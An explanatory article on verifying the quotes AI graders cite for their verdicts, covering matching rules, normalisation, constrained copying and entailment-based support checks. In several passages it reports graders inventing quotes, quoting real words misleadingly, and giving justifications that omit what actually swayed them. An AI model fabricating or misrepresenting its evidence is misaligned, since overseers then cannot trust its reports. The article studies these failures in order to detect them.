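# Checking that the evidence AI graders quote exists and supports their verdicts

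## What an AI grader's quote is meant to show

An AI grader, which much of the literature calls an "LLM judge", is a language model that scores another text, the graded text, against stated criteria. Developers use AI graders for work that ordinary code cannot mark, such as essays, medical advice, legal opinions or the transcript of a long conversation. A rubric lists the criteria, which are the requirements for the graded text, usually with a weight for each. The grader's decision on one criterion, such as met or not met, is a verdict.

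*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit with a typical design. It sends each criterion to the grader in a separate request, so that a good impression on one point is less likely to influence the next. The grader returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with an explanation of one or two sentences. Code then computes the score by multiplying each verdict by its criterion's weight, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the positive weights. For yes-or-no criteria, a met verdict counts as 1 and an unmet verdict as 0. Criteria with negative weights act as penalties. In a rubric with weights of 3, 1 and 1, one wrong verdict on the heaviest criterion changes the score by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a reader can't tell from the score alone where the mistake is.

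AI safety testers use graders in much the same way. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* is a tool that tests language models for worrying behaviour, such as unprompted flattery. One model holds a conversation with the model under test, and a grader then rates the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions. Each rating comes with a written justification that cites specific messages, and the viewing software links to those messages so that researchers can read them.

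### Why designers ask for a quote

A language model can easily write a free-form explanation, but such explanations are hard to check. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "unverifiable score attribution", meaning that the grader gives a score and some reasons but no evidence that a reader can check against the graded text. Rao and Callison-Burch require an explanation for every verdict but still warn that these explanations are rationalisations after the fact and cannot replace human review.

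A quote is the passage that the grader gives as evidence for a verdict. Ordinary code can run a quote check to find out whether those words are in the graded text. A person can also go straight to the passage without reading the whole text.

In one direct comparison, people reached correct judgements faster with a model's explanation than with passages from the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge details that a model had extracted from science articles. The study tested an answering model's output, not a grader's verdicts. The researchers had made about 30% of the details wrong on purpose. One group saw the full article, another saw three paragraphs picked out by a search algorithm, and a third saw a model's explanation of the detail. Correct judgements took an average of 45.8 seconds with the full article, 33.0 seconds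 with the paragraphs and 25.4 seconds with the explanation.

People were quickest with explanations, but explanations also made them too ready to accept details. The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the details, although only about 70% were right, while the paragraph group accepted 64.7%. We can estimate from the averages that the explanation group accepted roughly six in ten wrong details and the paragraph group about two in ten, so the paragraphs were clearly better for catching errors. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the explanation group also accepted nearly every detail that was right.

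That result applies only loosely to graders, because a search algorithm chose the paragraphs. A grader picks its own quote and can pick one that makes its verdict look better supported than it is. The model also wrote its explanations under instructions to justify the answer, and more neutral instructions might do less harm.

It is also unclear how much time people save when a system points them to the evidence. The studies at hand all concern answering models or web assistants. In *HoT* (2025), people checked answers nearly 25% faster when the model had highlighted the supporting facts, and *HANSEL* (2026) reports that interactive evidence made web agents' answers quicker and easier to check. But in *PageGuide* (2026), a study of a browser extension, checking text evidence took 70 seconds with or without the tool, though accuracy rose from 53% to 62% on tasks where people had to find information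 in long pages.

Evidence may persuade readers simply by being there. *DramaGrow* (2026) tested this on graders of serial drama. Panels of five readers, who did not know which setup had produced which output, voted on whether the evidence supported the grader's reasoning. The setup with the longest outputs and the most quoted evidence won a majority in 29 of 32 cases, against 16 and 25 for the other two. These votes measure whether readers accepted the reasoning, which the study analysed separately from the accuracy of the verdicts. A grader that quotes a lot may therefore win more trust than its accuracy justifies, which is a good reason to test the quotes themselves.

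### Four questions about one quote

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, separates three questions about a quote: whether the passage exists in the answer, whether it means in context what the grader says it means, and whether it justifies the points. A string search, which looks for one run of characters inside another, answers only the first. Research on the honesty of model explanations suggests a fourth question, which is whether the verdict depended on the passage or the grader decided on other grounds and found a suitable sentence afterwards.

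An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that someone asks a health chatbot about chest pain, and the chatbot replies:

> `**Call an ambulance** if the pain lasts longer than 15 minutes. Some websites say you can wait until morning, but that is unsafe.`

The asterisks are formatting marks, which most screens turn into bold type. An AI grader applies four criteria to this reply, one of them a penalty.

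| Criterion | Verdict | Evidence from the grader | Exact search | What a careful reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain persists | Met | "Call an ambulance if the pain lasts longer than 15 minutes" | Not found | A sound quote that lacks the bold marks |
| Sends the user to hospital without delay | Met | "go to the emergency department immediately" | Not found | An invented quote |
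| Advises the user to wait (penalty) | Met | "you can wait until morning" | Found | The reply mentions this advice and calls it unsafe |
| Asks about medication | Not met | "does not ask about medication" | Not found | A correct verdict with nothing to quote |

An exact match requires the quote to appear in the graded text character for character. Here that test rejects the valid ambulance quote, because two asterisks come between "ambulance" and "if", and accepts the quote that reverses the reply's meaning. A normalised match, which ignores differences such as formatting marks, would accept the ambulance quote but would not change the results for the other three.

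The quote about waiting is the worrying one because every word of it appears in the reply, yet the grader has penalised the chatbot for advice that the chatbot warned against. Nagl describes the same problem in law exams, where a candidate may state a rule only to reject it. Catching this error requires a support check, in which a model or a person reads the quoted passage in context and decides whether it justifies the verdict.

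The medication verdict fails the search, but this doesn't count against it, because no sentence in the reply could show that a question is missing. A grader that must always supply a quote has to either leave the field empty or make something up. For omissions, Nagl would have the grader give a reason instead of a passage. In Hong and colleagues' rubric, each checklist item has an evidence type, and each type has its own verification rule. They define the auditability of a grading procedure as the share of evidence items that pass those rules. If the rules test only where the evidence appears in the text, a grader could get a perfect score with quotes like "you can wait until morning".

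Whether a passage justifies the points is harder still to judge, because that depends on the grading standard as well as the passage's wording. If the criterion for the ambulance quote had been "tells the user to call an ambulance at once", the quote would still be real and the grader would still have understood it. But two doctors could reasonably disagree about whether the reply earns the credit, because it attaches a 15-minute condition.

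Human graders often disagree like this. Nagl cites a German study in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts from a mock law exam. The graders had a model solution but no scheme for allocating points. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale that runs to 18. Nagl therefore leaves questions of meaning and points to the human examiner.

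Even when all of this goes well, the verdict may rest on something else. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested graders by attaching labels to the texts they compared, saying, for example, that a human or a language model had written them. On one set of creative-writing comparisons, swapping the human and model labels flipped 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 22% of Gemini's. The graders' justifications never mentioned the labels. Similarly, a label saying that a cardiologist wrote the chest-pain reply might sway a grader towards "met", and the grader would then accurately quote the ambulance sentence as its evidence.

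One can test the supposed cause of a verdict by changing it and grading again. Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) did this with the criterion in *TenetBench*, where a grader decides whether a chatbot's answer breaches a given clause of a professional code of ethics. They took 300 answers that the grader had judged to be violations and swapped the clause for one from another profession's code. The verdict changed to "not violated" in 91% of cases. When they reran the grader three times with the original clause, the three runs agreed on all 300 answers, so random variation cannot explain the change. This is good evidence that the grader read the clause, but it doesn't show which part of the answer, if any, the grader relied on. Testing that would require altering the passage, for instance by deleting the ambulance sentence from the chatbot's reply, and checking whether the verdict changes.

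How much dependence matters depends on the auditor's purpose. An auditor who only needs to know whether one verdict is right can stop after finding a real passage that justifies it, whatever happened inside the model. Someone who plans to trust the same grader with the next ten thousand texts has more reason to care about dependence, since a grader that responds to author labels will give wrong verdicts when the labels don't match the quality of the texts.

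### Graders and answering models

Most research on quotes concerns models that answer a user's question and cite or quote a source in support, rather than models that grade. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on such answering systems and found that only 13% deal with quotes, compared with 75% for citations. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a recent example from medicine, models answer clinical questions and support their claims with word-for-word quotes from guidelines.

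Answering models and graders use quotes to support different kinds of claim. An answering model might quote a cardiology guideline to support a medical claim, such as that people with lasting chest pain should call an ambulance. The grader quotes the chatbot's reply to show that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. That claim is only about what the reply says, so it can be correct even if the medical advice is bad.

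In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues built AI graders that score whether the citations in another system's report support its sentences. A high score is evidence that the other system cites its sources well, but not that a grader can produce sound quotes for its own verdicts.

A quote check works as well on graders as on answering models, because searching for a string works the same way whoever wrote it. Support checks need more care, because a check on a grader's quote has to include the surrounding text. *Verifiable by Construction* instructs the checking model to treat the quote as the only source of support and the user's question only as context. If the quote contradicts even one point of the claim, that outweighs any support elsewhere. These rules are sensible for a clinical claim, but the quote-only rule would fail on the chest-pain reply, because "you can wait until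 morning", read alone, looks like full support for the verdict that the reply advises waiting.

Failure rates measured on answering models apply less well to graders. Schreieder and colleagues report in their survey that 58% of the approaches that draw on outside evidence retrieve documents before the model writes. A grader normally has the whole graded text in its prompt, so it cannot retrieve the wrong document. The most similar setting is in-context attribution, where the user supplies the evidence in the prompt, which makes up 20% of those approaches. Where nobody has measured graders directly, error rates from that setting are probably the best available estimate. But a chatbot's reply may be full of asterisks, bullet points and typing errors, which make a faithful quote harder to match than one from edited prose such as a clinical guideline.

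Research on answering models offers little help with omissions. An answering model can leave out a sentence if it finds no support for it. But when a grader has to judge whether a reply asks about medication, and the reply doesn't, the grader must still give a verdict, and there is no passage it can quote to support the correct one.

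## Testing whether the quote is in the text

A quote check needs only a few lines of ordinary code and no language model, so a developer can afford to run it on every verdict. The code goes through five steps:

1. Choose the text to search.
2. Normalise the quote and the text in the same way.
3. Search the normalised text for the normalised quote.
4. Convert each match into a position in the original text.
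5. Return the type of match and its position, or "not found".

*Spec 053* (2026), a design document for software that scores clinical interviews on the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire, includes working code for most of these steps. The software's grader collects quotes from the interview transcript for each item. In the document's example of an invented quote, a patient says "I've been feeling okay lately" and the model returns "I feel hopeless and worthless every day". In one mode the software also uses the quotes to look up reference cases, so before the developers added the check, an invented quote could distort the results without triggering an error.

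### Setting up the search

Developers can make two mistakes when choosing which text to search for a quote. The first is to search the grader's whole prompt, which normally contains the rubric as well as the graded text, and sometimes a reference answer. The check would then accept a phrase the grader copied from the rubric. The second is to search less than the grader read. In Inspect Petri, the model that runs the test conversation can return to an earlier point and try something else. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the grader reads every branch of the conversation, including the abandoned ones. A check that searched only the final branch would reject genuine quotes from the others.

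Normalising removes differences that don't matter. The code in *Spec 053* straightens curly quotation marks, deletes invisible characters, reduces runs of spaces to one, converts everything to lower case and removes tags such as "<laughter>". It doesn't remove the asterisks that mark bold type, so it would reject the ambulance quote from the chest-pain reply. This is harmless for transcripts of speech, which have no bold type, but a grader of chatbot replies needs a rule for formatting marks.

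Any of these rules can also erase a difference that matters. Removing all punctuation turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg". The tag rule in *Spec 053* deletes everything from "<" to ">", so it would shorten "a pulse < 50 or > 120" to "a pulse 120". It is safer to start with few rules and add one only when genuine quotes fail without it.

Normalising also shifts positions. Once the code has removed the asterisks from the chest-pain reply, the ambulance quote runs from character 0 to 58, but in the original reply it runs from 2 to 62. The code has to record which original character each normalised character came from. Otherwise the reviewer's screen will highlight the wrong words, and a later support check may use the wrong context.

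The original version of Petri, which Anthropic's alignment team built, has a useful format for storing the result. According to Petri's *Transcript System*, each part of a citation holds a message's identifier, the quoted text, and where the quote starts and ends in that message. Other fields cover text that the tested model sent to a tool, such as a search engine. The position stays empty if the software can't find the quote. Code should also confirm that the fields agree with each other. In the documentation's sample record, the quote has 32 characters but the positions, 45 and 75, are only 30 apart. This is harmless in a made-up sample, but in a real record the highlighted passage would differ from the quote.

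Developers also have to decide what to do with a quote that fails the check. *Spec 053* drops every quote that fails. If none are left, the software logs an error and by default continues without evidence, to keep the patient in the study. A stricter setting stops the assessment instead. The log records only counts and scrambled identifiers because the transcripts are confidential. Keeping the failed quote next to its verdict, marked "not found", is better for auditing a grader because a reviewer can then see whether the grader invented a sentence or only dropped a comma.

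### Four matching rules

Exact and normalised matching both fail if the grader leaves words out of the middle of a quote or changes a few letters. Two looser rules allow for these differences.

An elided match handles quotes with an ellipsis in the middle. The code splits the quote at the ellipsis and requires each fragment to occur in the text, in the same order and without overlapping.

A fuzzy match accepts a passage that is similar enough to the quote. One common measure uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. For a quote q and a passage p, the similarity is

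`s(q, p) = 1 − d(q, p) / max(|q|, |p|)`

where d is the edit distance and the vertical bars mean the number of characters. The code looks for the passage with the highest similarity and accepts the quote if that score reaches a threshold. The ambulance quote has 58 characters and the matching passage has 60 because of the two asterisks. The edit distance is 2, so the similarity is 1 − 2/60, or about 0.97.

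The table shows the result of applying each rule to the four chest-pain quotes and to a fifth quote that joins two pieces of the reply. The elided rule uses the normalised text, and the fuzzy rule uses the original.

| Quote | Exact | Normalised | Elided | Fuzzy (threshold 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Call an ambulance if the pain lasts longer than 15 minutes" | Not found | Found | Found | Found (0.97) |
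| "go to the emergency department immediately" | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| "you can wait until morning" | Found | Found | Found | Found (1.00) |
| "does not ask about medication" | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| "Call an ambulance [...] but that is unsafe" | Not found | Not found | Found | Not found |

The normalised rule does best here because it accepts the sound ambulance quote and rejects the joined one. No rule rejects the misleading quote about waiting.

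### Why no fuzzy threshold is safe

Suppose the reply also contained the sentence "You should not drive yourself to the hospital", and the grader quoted it as "You should drive yourself to the hospital". The quote omits four of the sentence's 45 characters ("not" and a space), so their similarity is 1 − 4/45, or 0.91. *Spec 053* suggests a starting threshold of 0.85 for its optional fuzzy mode. The function it uses counts edits slightly differently and gives 0.90, so the quote would pass with its meaning reversed.

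The problem gets worse with longer quotes, because the same four edits make up a smaller share of the text. At a threshold of 0.85, a quote of 27 or more characters can lose a "not" and still pass. Raising the threshold to 0.95 protects only quotes shorter than 80 characters, and many sentences are longer than that.

A strict rule can instead reject correct quotes. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) gives an example from a task where models had to copy place names from a text. The text had "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and the model returned "Saint-Gaudens". Any reader would call that a correct quote, but an exact search rejects it. So does the normalising code in *Spec 053*, which shortens runs of spaces but doesn't remove single ones. The similarity is 1 − 2/15, or 0.87, which is lower than the score for the quote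 that told the patient to drive. No threshold can therefore accept this harmless quote and reject the one about driving.

Other ways of measuring similarity have the same weakness. LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, part of the documentation for a library that extracts information from text, describes a fuzzy search that compares words instead of characters. The search looks for the quote's words in the same order in the source and accepts a passage if enough of them appear close together. A quote that has lost a "not" does well on this test because all its remaining words are in the source.

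Fuzzy matching is safer when used only to find the passage the grader probably meant. Code can then compare the quote and the passage word by word, and send the verdict to a human if they differ in a negation, a number or a name. It should also replace the grader's wording with the original before anyone relies on the quote. The code in *Spec 053* instead passes on the grader's version, so in fuzzy mode the software would treat an altered quote as validated evidence. Fuzzy mode is off by default, though, because the developers were concerned that it would let paraphrases through.

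A check can also report how closely the quote matches the text instead of giving a pass or fail. LangExtract labels its results "exact", "lesser", "fuzzy" or "not found", and records no position for "not found" results. An auditor could accept the exact matches automatically and look at a sample of the rest.

Quotes that almost match the text are common enough to plan for, because language models tend to tidy up text as they copy it. Semin and colleagues note that models correct typing errors, change capital letters and even correct false statements. This is especially a problem in grading student essays. If the criterion concerns spelling and the grader corrects a misspelt word when quoting it, the quote no longer contains the error it was meant to show.

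### Matches that show very little

Very short quotes match almost any text. A search for "safe" succeeds in the chest-pain reply because "unsafe" contains it. Requiring whole words fixes that case, but a single common word will still match most long texts. In most programming languages, an empty quote matches every text, so *Spec 053* rejects any quote that is empty after normalising.

Some developers set a minimum length for quotes. GopherCite, an early question-answering model from DeepMind, lost points during training for quotes that were empty, fell below a set length or did not match the source (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). But a one-word quote can be important evidence, such as a patient's "No" to a question about suicidal thoughts. For graders of transcripts, asking for the message number along with a short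 quote is probably better than banning short quotes.

Joining fragments with an ellipsis can change their meaning. The quote "Call an ambulance [...] but that is unsafe" passes the elided rule because both halves are in the reply in that order, but it makes the chatbot appear to warn against calling an ambulance. To catch this, the code should retrieve the omitted words and include them in the support check. Requiring all fragments to come from the same sentence instead would reject some good quotes. For example, Menick and colleagues showed their model a fair sample quote that joins "The balance sheet" to "best demonstrates the basic accounting equation", leaving out more than a full sentence. The same-sentence rule would also miss "You should [...] drive yourself to the hospital", where the ellipsis replaces a single word.

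Sometimes a grader joins fragments without marking the gap. The LangExtract library handles this case with its "lesser" label, which means that it matched the opening words of the quote and ignored the rest. For example, "Call an ambulance but that is unsafe" would match only "Call an ambulance". A quote check should count a partial match like this as a failure, because the rest of the quote is unconfirmed.

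If the quoted words appear several times in the text, as when a chatbot repeats "I can't help with that", a reviewer can't tell from the quote alone which occurrence the grader meant. Some developers ask the model to add an occurrence number, such as 2 for the second time the words appear. Semin and colleagues tested this on random sequences of about 100 words, in which models had to pick out certain occurrences of a pattern and ignore others. Adding the number raised scores by roughly 30 to 50 percentage points. It made no clear difference on tasks where phrases seldom repeat, and it depends on the model's ability to count, which is unreliable. A quote check can instead record every position where the quote appears and treat the quote as ambiguous if the occurrences would support different verdicts.

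A quote can be in the transcript but come from the wrong speaker. If a user asks "Can I take a double dose?" and the chatbot answers "No", a grader could quote "take a double dose" as proof that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, and the quote would pass a search of the full transcript. The same could happen with *Spec 053*, which searches the transcript as one long string. If the transcript includes the interviewer's questions, a question about hopelessness could pass as the patient's own statement. In Petri, the "user" is a language model used to provoke bad behaviour, so confusing the two speakers could be particularly misleading. Storing the speaker with each message, and searching only the messages of the person or model that the criterion is about, would prevent this error.

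### Training and forcing models to copy exactly

Developers can also try to prevent bad quotes instead of catching them afterwards. One approach is to train the model to copy more. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, call their version Quote-Tuning. They used it on answering models, which had to quote Wikipedia from memory. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and measured how much of each answer came word for word from Wikipedia:

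`QUIP = (25-character runs in the answer that also occur in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character runs in the answer)`

They then paired answers of similar length and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher score. For one Llama 2 model, the average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, and the largest relative gain in their experiments was 130%. This training makes word-for-word copying more common but doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is an exact copy. One could adapt the method to graders by measuring overlap with the graded text instead of Wikipedia. But a grader trained this way might learn to quote more than it needs, because the score doesn't measure whether the copied words are relevant.

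Constrained decoding gives a firmer guarantee. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible token at each step. Code can rule out some tokens before the model chooses. GopherCite, an early example, wrote its answer freely and then produced a marker that opened a quote. After that, the code allowed only tokens that continued a passage in the source documents or closed the quote. Without this constraint, the largest model copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time after its first round of training. The constraint was only a prototype, so the researchers also kept the penalty for wrong quotes.

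Semin and colleagues' LogitMatch applies the same idea to the structured output that many graders produce, constraining only the field that holds the quote. In their example, the model using LogitMatch copied "Saint - Gaudens" with its spaces. But the method needs access to the model's token scores, which developers have when they run a model themselves but often lack when they use a commercial one. It also can't identify which of several identical passages the model was quoting.

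In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) solved the problem of repeated passages by making the model write out the entire text again. At each step the model could only copy the next piece of text or open or close a tag around a passage, so the position of every tagged passage was certain. The method reproduced the text exactly in all but 0.022% of 255,312 runs. In the failures, a reasoning model had run out of space or never finished its reasoning. An unconstrained method that used context to locate each passage lost 8.5% of them. The tests covered tasks such as finding names and translation errors, not grading, but copying a text is the same job in both. The main drawback for graders is the extra output, because a grader that handles 20 criteria in separate requests would have to write out the graded text 20 times.

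Constrained decoding ensures that the words come from the source, but the model can still start or stop in the wrong place. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles, code and random strings. With a simple constraint that allowed only text from the source, the average share of perfect copies was 51.6%, compared with 51.9% without it. The constraint failed every time on contracts because the models had to put the clauses inside a structured format that it didn't allow for. The researchers' own method, CopyGen, which learns when to start and stop copying, reached 70.3%.

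In one of their examples, a model had to copy a laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence, leaving out the control group. Every word it copied was correct. A grader could make the same mistake with the chest-pain reply by stopping after "you can wait until morning". Neither a quote check nor a source-only constraint would detect the missing warning.

### Pointing to a passage instead of copying it

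In Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting*, the model chooses a section of the source and an ordinary database lookup fetches the words, so the model can't alter the quote. Yeung proposed this for healthcare, where even a low rate of invented text may be unacceptable. Willison (2024) pointed out that the model may still choose a misleading section.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a commercial feature that works in a similar way. The software splits a document into sentences, the model outputs the locations of the sentences it relies on, and code extracts their text. Developers can also divide the document into blocks themselves, which Anthropic recommends for transcripts. Anthropic says the citations are ["guaranteed to contain valid pointers"](Anthropic).

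Some claims may come without a citation, and a prompt that asks only for structured JSON output may produce few citations or none. Many graders return their verdicts in that format, so developers may have to change the prompt and then check that each verdict has a citation.

When a grader points to a whole sentence and code copies it, the quote can't omit or alter part of that sentence, as a freely chosen quote can. In the chest-pain reply, a grader that pointed to the advice about waiting would also include "but that is unsafe", and the code would copy the asterisks exactly. But if the chatbot had put its warning in a separate sentence, the grader could still point to the advice alone.

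The text the model reads has to include the numbers. When Semin and colleagues asked models for character positions without numbering the text, the models often gave positions that cut words in half or lay outside the text. Inserting position numbers before each word raised scores on finding names by 24 to 52 percentage points, but the method still did worse overall than copying, perhaps because the numbers made the text harder for the models to process. Numbering whole sentences or messages adds far fewer numbers to the text.

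Inspect Scout, a library for analysing transcripts with AI graders, numbers the messages in a transcript. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* gives an example in which a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant refuses. The software labels the two messages [M1] and [M2] and asks the grader whether the assistant refused. The grader answers yes and mentions [M2] in its explanation. Code then finds the label and stores a link to the original message. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that when a transcript is too long for one request, the software splits it and continues the numbering from one part to the next, so each label refers to only one message.

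*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, recommends asking graders for references like these. It says that graders sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript, and that requiring them to cite the relevant section, for example by line number, makes this less common. This is advice from experienced users, and the guide gives no measurements for it.

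Message numbers are less precise than quotes. A single message from an AI agent can be thousands of words long, and a reviewer who follows a link to it still has to find the relevant line. Inspect Petri now uses message numbers in its summaries and justifications, whereas the original Petri also stored the quoted words. If a grader gives both a message number and a quote, code can search for the quote in that message alone. This settles most questions about which copy of a repeated passage the grader cited and who said it, and it makes short quotes like "No" usable.

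A valid reference can still point to an irrelevant passage. If a grader decides that the chest-pain reply asks about medication and cites the message containing that reply, the link will work, but a reviewer who follows it will find nothing about medication.

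## Testing whether the quote supports the verdict

A support check should reject a real but misleading quote such as "you can wait until morning". Most support checks were designed to test whether a source cited by an answering model supports a sentence, and they need some changes to work for graders.

### Entailment and the "according to" test

A passage entails a statement if a reader who accepts the passage must accept the statement. "The chatbot told the user to call an ambulance after 15 minutes of pain" entails "The chatbot mentioned an ambulance", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. Researchers call the passage the premise and the statement the hypothesis.

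*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test of support that people without training in logic can apply. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if a typical reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". In the paper's example, an encyclopedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. A reader can fairly say that, according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though the reader has to calculate his age from the dates.

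The statement also has to make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't say who "he" is or when this was true. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether each statement was clear before showing them the source. They found this order crucial, since readers who can see the source tend to use it to fill in what a vague statement leaves out. The annotators then had to reject any statement that the source supported only in part, or that left out important context.

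A statement can pass this test and still be false, because the source may be wrong. The test suits graders because their verdicts are only about what the graded text says.

### The ALCE scores

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built the test into an automatic benchmark called ALCE. Answering models have to support each statement with citations to short passages, and an entailment model scores the citations. Write E(p, s) = 1 if the entailment model finds that p entails s, and 0 if it doesn't. For a statement s that cites a set of passages C, citation recall is

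`recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and E(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0`

where E(C, s) treats all the passages, joined together, as one premise. Recall therefore measures whether the evidence as a whole is enough. Citation precision looks for passages that add nothing. A passage c is irrelevant if

`E(c, s) = 0 and E(C without c, s) = 1`

which means that c isn't enough alone and the other passages are enough without it. Then

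`precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0`

ALCE averages recall over all statements and precision over all citations.

The same formulas apply to quotes. Suppose a grader gives two quotes from the chest-pain reply. Quote A is "Call an ambulance if the pain lasts longer than 15 minutes", and quote B is "Some websites say you can wait until morning, but that is unsafe".

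| Statement | A alone | B alone | A and B | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain persists | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The reply tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain persists and warns against waiting until morning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Quote A supports the shorter statement by itself and quote B is irrelevant, so only A earns a point for precision. The longer statement needs both quotes, so each earns a point.

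One of the scores' two weaknesses for grading is that a grader could quote the entire reply. Gao and colleagues tested a similar trick on their own benchmark. They used the top search result as the answer and had it cite itself, and the citation scores were almost perfect. Precision doesn't prevent this, because a quote of the whole reply is never irrelevant. Anyone who uses these scores for graders should also limit the length of quotes.

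The other weakness is that E has only two values, so it can't record partial support. If a grader cites both the whole reply and quote A for the longer statement, A counts as irrelevant under the formula, although it supports half of the statement. Gao and colleagues' human annotators could choose "partially supports", and the researchers give this as one reason automatic precision is lower than human precision.

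Developers still use these scores but have mostly replaced the entailment model. ALCE used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on premise-hypothesis pairs. Many developers now prompt a general language model for a rating. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), which tests long financial analyses, calls this kind of check industry standard. Other developers train small models specifically to check claims. In 2026 several companies also released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models held the top five places on the main public leaderboard for support checkers in November 2026.

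Prompts have reintroduced the label "partially supported", but the support labels aren't always literal. In the prompt from *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, "fully supported" means that the source supports *most* of the statement. "Partially supported" means that the source supports more than half of it, even if it contradicts a small part of the rest. Under Rashkin and colleagues' rules, a statement with a contradicted part would fail. Two published rates of "full support" may therefore measure different things.

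### From a criterion to a statement

In ALCE the source is the premise and the model's answer supplies the hypothesis. A grader's quote comes from the graded text, so the graded text becomes the premise and the rubric supplies the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used this direction in another part of ALCE, where the entailment model tested whether an answer entailed three claims from a reference answer. The adaptation has four steps:

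1. Turn the criterion and the verdict into a full sentence about the graded text.
2. Take the quote from the graded text, with its speaker and enough of the surrounding text to make its meaning clear.
3. Have a checker decide whether the passage gives full, partial or no support to the sentence.
4. Score the result strictly and leniently.

In step 1, the criterion "Tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain persists" with the verdict "met" becomes "The reply tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain persists". With the verdict "not met", it becomes "The reply does not tell the user to call an ambulance if the pain persists". Penalties need care, because a "met" penalty means the reply did the bad thing. The penalty in the chest-pain example therefore becomes "The reply advises the user to wait", without a "not".

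It is best to write these sentences from the rubric before grading starts. If the grader writes the sentence after choosing a quote, it can weaken the claim until the quote supports it, for example by changing "tells the user to call an ambulance" to "discusses emergency care". Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first for the same reason.

Step 2 matters because many quotes aren't statements. "Call an ambulance" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, and an entailment model may handle it badly. The code can turn it into a usable premise by adding a frame such as "The chatbot's reply to the user contains this passage: ..." The frame also identifies the speaker.

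For step 4, let F, P and N be the numbers of verdicts whose quotes give full, partial and no support:

`strict support = F / (F + P + N)`

`lenient support = (F + P) / (F + P + N)`

The next table applies the steps to three verdicts on the chest-pain reply. The second criterion is new. For the penalty, the checker sees the full sentence around the quote.

| Statement | Passage | Support | Strict | Lenient |
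|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain persists | "Call an ambulance if the pain lasts longer than 15 minutes" | Full | 1 | 1 |
| The reply says when to call an ambulance and what to do until it arrives | "Call an ambulance if the pain lasts longer than 15 minutes" | Partial | 0 | 1 |
| The reply advises the user to wait | "Some websites say you can wait until morning, but that is unsafe" | None | 0 | 0 |

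Strict support is 1/3 and lenient support is 2/3. The invented quote about the emergency department is not tested here because it already failed the quote check, and the verdict about medication has no quote to test.

The partial result in the second row could mean that the verdict is wrong or that the quote is too short. Here the verdict is wrong, because the reply never says what to do until the ambulance arrives. If a longer reply gave that advice in another paragraph, the verdict would be right. A developer can separate the two cases by asking the grader for a second quote and testing the two quotes together, as in ALCE recall. Splitting the criterion in two is better still, because each half then gets its own verdict and quote.

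For a yes-or-no criterion, strict support is the more meaningful score, since a reply that does half of what the criterion requires hasn't met it. A competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also used strict scoring in its 2025 round. Graders decided whether each answer gave full, partial or no support to each key fact on a list, and the main score counted only essential facts with full support (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

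### Criteria that no passage can settle

The method works well for criteria of the form "mentions X", because one passage that mentions X is enough and nothing elsewhere in the text can undo it. It works nearly as well for "tells the user to do X", although a later sentence might withdraw the advice.

The criterion "is well organised" is different because it depends on how all the parts of a text fit together. A grader could quote an opening such as "I will first describe the symptoms and then the treatment", but the essay might then do neither. So an accurate checker has to fail every quote for this criterion, even when the verdict is right. A checker that passes such a quote has probably judged something easier, such as whether the sentence sounds organised.

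For other criteria, a quote can support only one of the two verdicts. If the criterion is "every medical claim has a source", quoting a single claim without a source justifies "not met", but no short quote can justify "met". Counting criteria, such as "gives at least two examples", need several quotes. Ratings are even harder to support with quotes. When Inspect Petri's grader rates a transcript 7 out of 10 for flattery, a quote can show that the model flattered the user, but not that the rating should be 7 instead of 6.

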